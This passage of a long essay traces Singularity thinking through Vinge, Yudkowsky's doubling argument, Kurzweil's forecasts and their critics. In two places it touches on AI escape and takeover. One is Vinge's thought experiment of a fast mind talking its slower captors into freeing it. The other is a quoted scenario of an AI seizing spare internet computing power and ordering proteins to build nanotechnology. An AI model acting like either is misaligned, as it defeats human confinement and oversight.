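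Vinge explained why progress would speed up by comparing people with natural selection. An animal species adapts mostly because its unfit members die, but a person can imagine an action and reject it, which Vinge thought solves many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these imagined trials much faster than people do would differ from people as people differ from animals. Moravec had similar plans for robots. A robot that imagined falling downstairs could learn to avoid the top of the staircase without actually falling. The comparison works as long as the imagined world behaves like the real one. A mind that does not know how a new drug affects the liver cannot find out by imagining the experiment, no matter how many times it does so.

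### Amplifying people

Vinge thought intelligence amplification would be easier than AI because it starts from a working mind, and he added that it was happening anyway, often without its developers noticing. He suggested that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test. Even if he was right, the example supports him less than he supposed, because the workstation supplies calculation and stored facts but doesn't speed up the person's judgement, which was also the limit on Licklider's partnership.

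His projects for computer scientists included letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing software that takes guidance from its users as well as giving them answers. He wanted groups to use local networks to share databases easily and keep members' egos out of the work. He rated the internet highest. He thought the computers of the day would collapse under their own complexity if the people who ran them could not get help from one another on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. Usenet is a good example of wider communication making people more effective without making them think faster.

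Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer than AI, but he ended up unsure. He thought it could create "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one, because people evolved over millions of years to compete.

### Links into the brain

Vinge also considered connecting computers directly to the nervous system, and his three proposals show how quickly the difficulty rises with bandwidth.

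A link of 100 bits per second seemed feasible to him. The electrodes might not have to reach exactly the right neurons, because the brain could learn to use the ones they did reach. The link was meant for people disabled by a stroke, who otherwise had to pick words and commands from menus. Its rate is about two and a half times what Coupé and colleagues later measured for speech, so even this modest link would let a paralysed patient keep up with a fluent speaker.

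He suggested plugging into the optic nerve to get about a million bits per second. The nerve has a million fibres, so it could easily carry this at about one bit per fibre each second. But the engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. The benefit is also doubtful. People with normal sight can already use this channel by looking at a screen, and they take in the meaning of a page far more slowly than their eyes take in its image. An optic-nerve link would help blind people a great deal, but it would not by itself help a sighted person think.

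Adding a new channel to the brain would be far harder. Vinge thought that inserting a grid of electrodes into an adult brain "certainly won't do it", because the brain has no circuits ready to use the signals. But if the grid were there while an embryo's brain was forming, the brain might organise itself around it. He proposed trying this in animals, expected little from the first years, and hoped that it might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". In people, the method could not help anyone already born, and parents would have to choose the hardware before knowing whether it worked.

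### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity came out of an argument with Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He thought that even this prisoner, who is only weakly superhuman, would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to freedom over several years of the prisoner's time.

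He wrote that such a mind would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. At a speedup of a million to one, three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the mind. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which would take only a day or so at that speed. By his reckoning, a weakly superhuman mind would therefore do most of its original thinking in the first day or two.

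Vinge found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. He doubted that a speeded-up dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, but added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired it first.

The example gives good reason to think that speed cannot supply an ability a mind completely lacks. It applies less well to sped-up people, who, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn and build on it. Within a thousand years, people developed calculus and vaccines with little or no change in the human brain. A fast human mind could therefore learn a great deal, perhaps even how to rewire itself, so weak superhumanity might lead to the strong kind. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence pictured only fast people, and that strong superhumanity was the better guide to life after the Singularity.

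### Minds without fixed edges

Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths, including some far above speech or writing. He thought this would undermine the ordinary idea of a self. People now think of themselves as separate because so little information passes between them. If minds could copy parts of themselves and merge them with other minds, a self might grow to deal with a large problem and shrink afterwards.

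Vinge thought that the usual ideas of good and evil rested on isolated, unchanging minds with narrow links between them. Suppose ten engineers link their minds in the morning to design a bridge and separate in the evening. While they are linked, it may be unclear whether they are ten people or one. If the bridge falls down, it is also unclear whom to blame, since perhaps none of them remembers making the decision alone. Vinge suggested that there might one day be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection.

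High bandwidth alone does not seem enough to make two minds one. Two computers can exchange huge amounts of data while running unrelated programs, and nobody would call them one mind. How the parts use the information must matter too, for instance whether they share goals and memories. Still, Vinge's point explains why he saw better communication as more than a convenience. Good had expected fast links between machines to make their number a matter of definition, and Vinge applied the same idea to people.

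### How Vinge thought it might fail

Vinge described a world in which the Singularity never came. He mentioned the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against machine minds, but gave more space to a dispute about neurons. At the Thinking Machines workshop, some participants thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

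At Moravec's rate of progress, a factor of a thousand takes twenty years and a factor of ten billion about sixty-seven, which would put parity around 2059. For parity never to arrive, as in Vinge's failure case, hardware would have to stop improving before then. Vinge's reason to expect this was that as chips became more complicated, people would be unable to design better ones without automating the design work, and they could not automate enough of it without intelligent machines. Performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have very powerful computers and perhaps a golden age, but progress would end and nothing would ever "wake up".

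This is one of the few places where an advocate of the Singularity said in advance what would count against it. The levelling off did not happen as Vinge described. Processor clock speeds stopped rising much in the mid-2000s, mostly because of heat, but manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by running more processors in parallel. The evidence therefore counts against his failure case as a whole, but it doesn't settle how much a neuron computes, which still matters to anyone who wants to copy one.

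### Yudkowsky's doubling series

In November 1996 a discussion of superhuman minds on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, produced a much simpler argument. Robin Hanson, later known as an economist, had objected that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17 and later a leading writer on the dangers of AI, answered that greater intelligence was not even necessary. He argued in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Yudkowsky, 1996) that computer power doubles every two years, so it doubles every two *subjective* years, and it therefore reaches infinity four years after computer researchers (evidently artificial ones that run on computers) "reach human equivalence".

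A later version of the argument, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes, inserts a step: computing speed doubles every two years *of work*. If work causes the doubling, and the workers themselves run on computers, then faster computers get the work done in less time on the calendar. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take one outside year, the following two take six months, and so on:

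2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, the elapsed time is 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years.

| Doublings completed | Speed-up factor | Time needed for the next doubling | Time left before the four years are up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 17 hours | 34 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

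The total comes to four years because the researchers move to new hardware only at the end of each doubling. If they could upgrade continuously, the same reasoning would give 2 ÷ ln 2, or about 2.9 years. The mathematics is sound either way, and the conclusion is a singularity in the strict sense, a point where a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. But the sum needs several premises:

1. Artificial researchers of human ability exist, and there are enough of them to do all the work that human researchers did.
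2. Doubling the speed of computers doubles the speed at which these researchers think.
3. Two subjective years of work are enough for every doubling, however many have gone before.
4. Nothing in the process takes a fixed amount of outside time.
5. There is no physical limit to the speed of a computer.

### What the critics said

Hanson (1996), in a reply under the same title, argued that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky had not shown that it doubles every two subjective years. William Kitchen (1996), in another reply, thought the distinction did not matter, because the argument begins with machines of human ability and requires only that they become faster. He was right about the arithmetic, but the result would be weak superhumanity at enormous speed, and whether that amounts to a Singularity depends on how far human-level thinking can go.

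Kitchen agreed with Hanson about subjective years. He pointed out that computers already helped to design computers by simulating circuits, laying out their wiring and checking the designs for errors. The industry had kept up its steady doubling only because the number of designers had grown considerably and their tools had improved. With a fixed team and fixed tools, each step would presumably have taken longer than the last. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to bring a similar steady doubling, perhaps with a shorter interval.

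Much depends on this. If each doubling takes *r* times as much work as the last, each interval is *r*/2 times as long as the one before.

- If *r* is 1, the total is Yudkowsky's four years.
- If *r* is 1.5, the series still has a finite sum, but it is eight years.
- If *r* is 2, every doubling takes two years for ever, which is ordinary Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years).
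- If *r* is more than 2, progress slows down.

Yudkowsky claimed that his recursion would outpace the difficulty of any task, however steeply it rose. That would be true of other tasks if computing power really became infinite, but not of making faster computers, because the series relies on that task not getting much harder.

Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, rejected the starting point. Leitl (1996) replied that computer development came in jumps and was already close to saturation, and that the rate at which processors could fetch data from memory was hardly rising. He was wrong about saturation, since Moravec found that the cost of computing fell even faster in the 1990s than before. His point about memory is more damaging because a mind has to consult its memories constantly. An artificial researcher with a processor twice as fast but the same slow memory would not think twice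 as fast.

None of these critics dwelt on the time it takes to build things. If manufacturing and testing take three months of the original two-year cycle, and faster thinking cannot shorten them, the cycles shrink towards three months rather than zero. Speed then never becomes infinite, so there is no mathematical singularity. It still grows a thousandfold in about six years, compared with just under four in Yudkowsky's version, and then sixteenfold every year.

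Physical limits would stop the series too, though only after many doublings. After thirty doublings, the 0.75 nanoseconds that light needs to cross a machine the width of a brain would feel as long as 0.8 seconds does to a person. The machine would have to keep shrinking to stay quick, and it cannot shrink below the size of its atoms. By then it would already be a billion times faster than a person, so the more serious doubt is whether the early doublings would come at the pace Yudkowsky assumed. No one on the mailing list had a measurement of how much harder each doubling was than the last.

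## Kurzweil's forecast and its critics, 1999 to 2026

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to measure how fast technology improves, which the mailing list had not done. He was known for a machine that reads print aloud to blind people and for his music synthesisers. In the 1970s he began to track trends in technology to time his inventions well. From 1999 he used the same trends to forecast that people would merge with their computers. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought Vinge's term to a mass audience.

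### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's central claim is that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to design the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks has also been speeding up. When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so he expects the exponential trend in computing to outlast the silicon chip.

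In 2005 Kurzweil said that the speed of fundamental technical change, or "paradigm shift", was doubling every ten years, and that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. He expected the second rate to rise, because cheaper computers bring in more money and the industry then spends more on research. Unlike Yudkowsky's series, neither trend ever reaches infinity.

Kurzweil calculated from the ten-year doubling that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. His method seems to apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. On that basis a hundred years of progress take 25 years (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100), the figure he gave a Nobel prizewinner who thought self-replicating nanomachines were a century away. If the rate rises smoothly, the same progress takes 30 years and the whole century yields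 about 15,000 years' worth. A much larger problem is that, although engineers can count operations per second, nobody has a unit of progress that covers the wheel, antibiotics and the World Wide Web.

To show that the acceleration is general, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the web, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next milestone on the other. Both scales were logarithmic, and the points fell near a straight line. He might have picked events that suited him, so he added fifteen lists by other people, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the editors of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and the points still fell near a line. But all the lists may share a bias, since people know the recent past in more detail than the distant past. A scholar in 1500 would probably have listed several events from the previous century and very few from the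 Stone Age, and could have drawn a similar line that ended in 1500.

Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that growth was reaching the "knee of the curve", where it becomes explosive. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near" that an exponential curve has no knee. It multiplies by the same factor in every period, and where it seems to bend depends on the graph's scale. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil explained that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see, rather than a point of infinity. This clarified what he meant by "singularity" but didn't establish where the bend is. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he put the start of the steep part in the early 2020s.

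### How he reached 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power in several ways. Moravec's retina method gave him about 10¹⁴ operations a second (100 trillion). Another estimate came from the engineer Lloyd Watts, who had modelled the parts of the brain that locate sounds and thought they needed 10¹¹ operations a second. Those parts contain roughly a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would again need about 10¹⁴. To be cautious, Kurzweil allowed a hundred times more, 10¹⁶, for a machine that does what a brain does. He allowed 10¹⁹ for a detailed copy of one person's brain.

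He then reached a date in four steps:

1. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ operations a second.
2. The world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing, which buys a billion such machines, or 10³⁵ operations a second.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each perform 10²⁶.
4. The machines built in that one year therefore have a billion times the computing power of all living people.

Kurzweil thought the machines built each year would match humanity's computing power in the early 2030s, but he didn't consider this a deep enough change to call the Singularity. He chose 2045 instead, when the machines built that year would have a billion times humanity's computing power. Nothing special happens at a billion, and the date would have moved by a decade or more if he had picked another large number. The calculation also equates computing operations with intelligence, although Kurzweil knew that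 intelligence also requires software.

The first step needs very fast growth. Kurzweil expected personal machines to match a brain by about 2020. To go from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ in the next 25 years, computing per dollar would have to double every nine months. In his 2024 book, he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005 and that the doubling time was about sixteen months. Doubling every year, the pace he gave in 2005, would have multiplied computing per dollar by 262,000 over those eighteen years. By his own numbers, the improvement was about 23 times smaller than he had expected, and the growth rate had not risen. At sixteen months per doubling, computing per dollar would grow 440,000-fold in 25 years instead of ten billion-fold, but he kept the date of 2045.

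### From brain scans to nanobots

Kurzweil expected to find the software by reverse engineering the brain, which means inferring its operating principles from detailed measurements. In 2005 he wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers already had good models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He predicted that they would understand all the regions in detail within two decades, and that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone.

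A machine with human abilities would then have several advantages over people. Its signals would be faster, and it could recall billions of facts exactly and repeat a skill without tiring. Kurzweil thought its ability to share knowledge was perhaps most important, since a person needs years to learn French but a machine could copy the skill from another machine. He imagined scientists a million times more intelligent than today's and a million times faster, who would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century, and the estimate includes no gain from the extra intelligence. Kurzweil offered no way to calculate that gain.

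Kurzweil also expected the machines to extend human brains. In his 2005 book, billions of nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell or smaller, would travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with nearby neurons. They could replace the input from the senses with a virtual world, and they would link the brain to artificial intelligence. The artificial part of a person's mind would double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so the artificial part would eventually do most of the thinking.

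By 2024 Kurzweil had a more specific plan. Nanobots would connect the top layers of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, to simulated neurons in the cloud. In a translated passage published by the Vietnamese news site Znews, he says that connecting these layers would be enough because much of the brain's work is basic processing, and some of it, such as regulating digestion, has nothing to do with thought. He estimated that this would take only millions to tens of millions of simultaneous connections. By comparison, the first patient of Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 1,024 electrodes.

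| | The 2005 book | The 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to match a brain | 10¹⁶ operations a second | 10¹⁴ or fewer |
| Doubling time of computing per dollar | about a year, and shortening | about sixteen months |
| Link to the brain | billions of nanobots | millions to tens of millions of connections |
| Nanobots in the brain | around 2030 | some time in the 2030s |
| Turing test | by the end of the 2020s | by 2029 |
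| What happens in 2045 | a year's new machines outdo all human brains a billion times | people have extended their minds "many millions-fold" |

Computing improved more slowly than Kurzweil forecast, but his new estimate of the brain is a hundred times lower, which saves almost nine years at the slower pace. His smaller number of connections also makes the link easier to build. He may well be right about both, and people ought to revise estimates when they learn more. But the revisions helped him keep the date, which is less trustworthy because it stayed fixed while the figures behind it changed a hundredfold.

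The millionfold gain would also be hard to reach by 2045. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the link first works, in the 2030s. If it has a thousand times the capacity in 2035, ten years of doubling every sixteen months would multiply that by about 180, giving 180,000 times in 2045. To reach even one million, the link would have to work by about 2032, start from a higher level or attract much more spending.

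A millionfold increase in computing would not necessarily make anyone think a million times better. Kurzweil expects better thought, not just more of it, because of how humans evolved. About two million years ago our ancestors gained extra neocortex and became human, and since then the birth canal has limited the size of the head. He compares people today to a monkey watching a film, which can see that the actors are talking but can't work out that their armour places the story in the Middle Ages. Another layer of cortex might let people understand ideas that are just as far beyond them now.

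This is at least an argument for what Vinge called strong superhumanity. But it assumes that the amount of cortex made the difference, and Good's example of whales, which have more neurons than people, had already cast doubt on that. The biological neurons would also stay slow, so if a decision had to pass through them, the person would decide at roughly the old speed. Otherwise, most of the thinking would happen in an AI system with a person attached, and people may disagree about whether that person had become more intelligent.

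### How the predictions turned out

Kurzweil's forecasts usually include dates, which makes them easier to check than most. The table includes a few forecasts from outside brain research to show where his method works.

| Forecast, and the year he made it | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A computer becomes world chess champion by 1998 (1990) | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
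| New treatments greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009 (1999) | Not met |
| Life expectancy above 100 by 2019 (1999) | About 79 in the United States in 2019 |
| Drugs that let people eat freely without gaining weight, in five to ten years (2005) | Not met; the main weight-loss drugs of the 2020s reduce appetite |
| Supercomputers match the brain by 2010 (2005) | A Japanese machine passed 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2011 |
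| Personal-computer-sized machines do so by 2020 (2005) | A good graphics card of 2020 was hundreds of times too slow at ordinary precision |
| Detailed understanding of all brain regions by about 2025 (2005) | Not met |
| Computers pass the Turing test by 2029 (1999) | Not yet due |

Kurzweil's predictions about computers were more accurate than those about bodies and brains. The science journalist Carl Zimmer, in *Can You Live Forever?*, attributed this to a gap between technical power and scientific understanding. By 2009, researchers had sequenced the complete genomes of more than 4,000 flu viruses, and the cost per virus had fallen to a few hundred dollars. Yet when swine flu reached New York that year, people still had to wash their hands and wait for a vaccine. The Human Genome Project, one of Kurzweil's favourite examples of exponential progress, finished on time, but for most common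 diseases it found many genes that each raise the risk by a barely measurable amount.

The forecasts about enhancing the brain depend more on biology than on computing. As of late 2026, nobody has nanobots in their brain, and the people with brain electrodes are patients with paralysis, Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. In 2026 Kurzweil took a role at Subsense, a company that wants to link brains to computers with nanoparticles, which are much simpler than robots. His deadline for nanobots is still years off, so he hasn't been proved wrong, but progress has been far slower than the yearly doubling he expected.

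Kurzweil's record on AI is much better. He says that a survey of AI experts in 2018 put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, but that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his prediction of 2029. He had held to that year since 1999, when many observers thought human-level AI would never happen. But his reasoning was partly mistaken. Forecasters changed their minds because of large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, which designers could build without a detailed understanding of the brain.

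### Does understanding get harder as it advances?

In October 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these approaches would succeed by 2045.

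They based this on what they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists study the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so each advance uncovers more work to do. Discoveries also come irregularly. Nobody could have used a graph of past progress to predict the discovery that adult brains rewire themselves. Hanson made the same objection to Yudkowsky, but about chips rather than science.

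Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. He mainly argued that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. Human DNA holds about 800 million bytes and much of it is repetitive, so he thought it would compress to about 50 million bytes, with about half of that for the brain. Since 25 million bytes cannot specify 100 trillion connections one at a time, he concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns and that researchers only have to find those patterns.

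Kurzweil was right that the brain's design must be repetitive, but that does not necessarily make it easy to discover. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people still took centuries to learn how to play well. The 25 million bytes are also closer to a recipe than to a plan, because a genome works only inside a cell that reads it, and a brain then spends years learning from the world.

The blogger Lincoln Cannon (2011) answered differently in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can scan a system and simulate it without understanding it. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this. A scan shows where the parts are, but a modeller must also know how each part behaves, and they thought that knowledge was not growing exponentially either.

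AI Impacts found the complexity brake hard to assess because neither side had comparable measures of progress in brain science or AI. Progress in understanding and duplicating human brains has since been slow, as Allen and Greaves expected. But they were badly wrong about AI research, which they thought was far from its goal and unlikely to speed up. They had assumed that people would need to understand intelligence before they could build an intelligent machine. Instead, engineers trained networks whose workings they only partly understood.

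The complexity brake is a stronger objection to altering brains than to building new ones, because an engineer adding a layer to someone's cortex has to fit it to what is already there.

### Is progress accelerating outside computing?

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann denied in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that technology in general was speeding up. His grandmother lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen computers and reproductive medicine change people's lives, but he thought his grandmother had lived through more change. Enthusiasts often cite charts that show productivity rising steeply after 1750. Nordmann attributed this rise to capitalism, which expands markets and divides labour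 more finely, and he did not equate such growth with technical progress.

In the comments below the article, one reader listed dozens of changes since 1957, from pacemakers and medical scanners to container shipping and satellite navigation. Another pointed out that Nordmann's illustrated timeline depended on which inventions he had chosen. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to Kurzweil's lists of milestones, because neither man had a unit of progress and both relied on examples they had selected.

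One reader made a better reply, arguing that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, which depends on whether people can make an AI that improves itself. This defends Good's argument, which requires only one very capable machine. It defends Kurzweil's forecast of enhanced brains less well, because that forecast requires medicine, scanning and nanotechnology to speed up along with computing.

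Nordmann also objected to extrapolating from a few points. People could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain-computer interface in 2002 and 40 bits a minute in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Twentyfold growth every four years would have reached the speed of speech, which Coupé and colleagues measured at 39 bits per second, by about 2012, but nothing like that happened. Nordmann thought the real limit was how intensely users had to concentrate to send each bit. By 2023, researchers had partly overcome this by decoding the signals of attempted speech, and patients in trials were communicating at roughly half the speed of ordinary talk. Nordmann was right to distrust the extrapolation, but a little too pessimistic about what engineers could do without a theory of thought.

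### The neural code

Nordmann and the science writer John Horgan both wrote for a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Horgan argued that nobody knew the neural code, the rules by which patterns of electrical pulses become perceptions, memories and decisions. The information might lie in how often a neuron fires, in the exact timing of its pulses, or in which cells fire together. The code might also change as a person learns. It might differ between people, which was already a difficulty for Moravec's plan to share memories.

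Kurzweil generally answers such objections by saying that researchers can model what a brain region does without knowing everything about how it does it. The speech decoders partly support him. Their designers recorded brain activity during each patient's attempts to speak and trained a program for that patient to match the recordings to words, without ever finding a universal code.

That method works for reading speech because the researchers know which sentence the patient was trying to say. It is much harder to see how anyone would do the same for an abstract idea, or for writing a new skill into the cortex, where there is no list of correct answers to train on. Horgan's objection therefore still applies to Kurzweil's enhanced brains, though not to AI systems, which can share skills by copying files.

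### Can anyone build the nanobots?

In the same issue the physicist Richard Jones doubted that the nanobots Kurzweil needs could work in the body. Drexler and his followers had designed rigid machines with gears and bearings. At the scale of a few nanometres, surfaces stick together, water is as hard to move through as syrup, and molecules constantly knock against every part. The molecular machines in living cells work in these conditions because they are soft. They fold themselves into shape, flex as they move and use the random knocks. Jones thought engineers should copy these methods, but he expected progress to be much slower and the results to look unlike tiny robots.

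Kurzweil had addressed a related objection in 2005. The chemist Richard Smalley had argued that a machine could not place atoms one by one because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. Kurzweil and Drexler replied that cells already contain molecular assemblers, the ribosomes, which build proteins to order. This shows that molecular machines are possible, but it doesn't answer Jones, who accepted that point and argued that what works in cells is a poor guide to rigid devices.

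Events over the following two decades have supported Jones's view. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to make almost any product from cheap raw materials by the 2020s, but in 2026 no factory can do this. An advanced AI might solve the design problems faster than people have, as Kurzweil expects, but it would still have to test the devices in living brains, and regulators would want several years of results.

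### The movement

The people who took up these ideas formed a small, overlapping group. The philosopher Max More and a friend founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, naming it after a word coined as the opposite of entropy. The Extropians who gathered around it favoured longer lives, greater intelligence and free markets. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their mailing list. Kurzweil thanked More, Moravec and Merkle for checking the science in his 2005 book, and Drexler for his ideas. They had real expertise, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had not been friends who read each other's drafts.

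Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. They first wanted to bring about superhuman AI quickly, but Yudkowsky soon decided that it could be disastrous if nobody knew how to make it safe, and the institute began working on that problem. From 2006 it held yearly Singularity Summits, where Kurzweil and other advocates spoke alongside working scientists. Kurzweil served as a director of the institute. He and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, a teaching company that took its first students in 2009. The university acquired the Summit in 2012, and the institute then became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Since then, the views of the optimists and of those worried about superhuman AI have diverged further.

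Zimmer attended the 2009 Summit in New York, where people wore lapel pins marked with an S and some gave Kurzweil a standing ovation. Afterwards he visited researchers who worked on brain implants and cognition-enhancing drugs. None of them took Kurzweil's vision seriously. But he found even their cautious forecasts unsettling, because they expected healthy people to take drugs to sharpen their minds and perhaps to carry implanted computers for life. The neuroscientist Martha Farah told him that some people were "way too quick to pooh-pooh" the Singularity.

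The New Atlantis, covering the same event, complained that Kurzweil answered common misconceptions and avoided his strongest critics. That may have been true of the talk, but his 2005 book has a long chapter that responds to critics, including their objections about software and the complexity of neurons.

### Religion and the fear of death

Many critics have compared belief in the Singularity to a religion. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editorial that opened the special issue, repeated the nickname "the rapture of the geeks". The nickname refers to the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of the world. In a later essay, Horgan called the movement an apocalyptic cult that posed as science.

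The religion scholar Robert Geraci compared Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that both groups felt trapped in a bad world, which for Moravec and Kurzweil was one of slow brains and dying bodies. Both expected a better world to replace it soon and believed that people would receive purified bodies fit to live there. Geraci also thought that such hopes helped to win public interest and money for robotics.

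Kurzweil's own language encourages the comparison with the Rapture. He writes of the universe "waking up" and of intelligence spreading through it as its destiny, and he describes the faith of his childhood as a reverence for human creativity. But he replied that being a "Singularitarian" is a matter of understanding, not faith. Unlike the Rapture, his forecast includes a mechanism that people can examine and dates they can check, and he does not promise a happy ending. In 2024 he wrote that human survival would be in question if people failed to manage the risks.

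Other critics point to a more personal motive. Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack at 57, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports Kurzweil as saying that this loss first led him to explore what future technology might do. He expects to bring his father back in some form. The profile *i robot* reports that a scientist who was due to teach at Singularity University said Kurzweil was having the most public midlife crisis of any man in history. IEEE Spectrum noted that believers tend to predict the Singularity will come just soon enough to save them from death.

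That suspicion is reasonable. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, so the date suits him only if medicine keeps him alive until then, which he has also forecast. But the inputs to his calculation are public, and anyone can replace them. Using 10¹⁹ operations for a brain instead of 10¹⁶ would add ten doublings, or thirteen years at the current pace. A wish to live may have made him less careful about biology, where all his errors were optimistic, but it can't explain why his forecasts about computers were so much more accurate.

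### Other explanations, and later critics

Nordmann thought the movement owed part of its success to the way scientists now work. A project that joins chips, cells and brains needs experts from several fields, and each has to trust the others' claims. A neuroscientist who would challenge an exaggerated claim about neurons may accept one about nanotechnology. This would explain why each part of the forecast impresses so many clever people outside the field it depends on.

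Kurzweil offers two psychological explanations for disbelief in his forecast. He told the Computer History Museum (2013) that people inherited a linear sense of the future from ancestors who had to guess where a moving animal would be next. He also sees "scientist's pessimism" in researchers so absorbed in today's difficulties that they forget how much better their tools will become. His best example is Tomaso Poggio, an expert on AI and the brain at MIT. In October 2014, Poggio estimated that a machine able to describe the content of an image was at least two decades away, and Google demonstrated one the next month. Scientists can be too pessimistic about their own field, but biologists who expected slow progress against cancer and heart disease were right, even if this kind of pessimism influenced them.

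The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a middle position in *The Singularity Is Far*. He agreed that people might have nanobots, superintelligent machines and uploaded brains in a hundred years, but thought this less likely than enthusiasts did. He did not think the possibility justified neglecting war, poverty or climate change in the meantime.

Later critics paid more attention to money and power. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argued that exponential trends always end, and that Moore's law lasted as long as it did because the chip industry kept spending more to sustain it. He also thought the promise of technological salvation suits rich technology executives because it turns every problem into one their products will solve. The New Republic's review, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, accepted that many of Kurzweil's forecasts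 about computing had come true. But it criticized him as far too trusting of the companies and governments that would own the technology, and complained that Kurzweil was merely disappointed when Meta ended a project to decode people's words from their brain activity.

Becker's point about spending is a serious objection to the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil counts rising research budgets as part of the mechanism, but a budget can't grow faster than the world economy forever. Once it stops doing so, progress has to come from better ideas and tools alone, and the trend would slow unless AI systems could do the research much more cheaply than people.

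## Whether faster thought is better thought, 2008 to 2026

Kurzweil imagined scientists who would think a million times faster than today's and make a century of progress in an hour. Kevin Kelly, who had already disputed the "knee" in Kurzweil's curve, thought such forecasts confused intelligence with work. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he supposed that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

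### Thinking and experiments

Kelly was responding to a scenario from the Singularity Institute in which a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and takes a few more hours to work out how artificial proteins fold. The AI then orders proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later they assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly called the mistake behind this scenario "thinkism", the belief that a clever enough mind can solve a problem just by thinking about it.

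Kelly argued that thinking can't replace missing data. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because biologists haven't yet done many of the necessary experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell could run faster, but someone would still have to check it against real cells, which wouldn't. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science, and hoped that it would do so significantly, but denied that the results would be instant.

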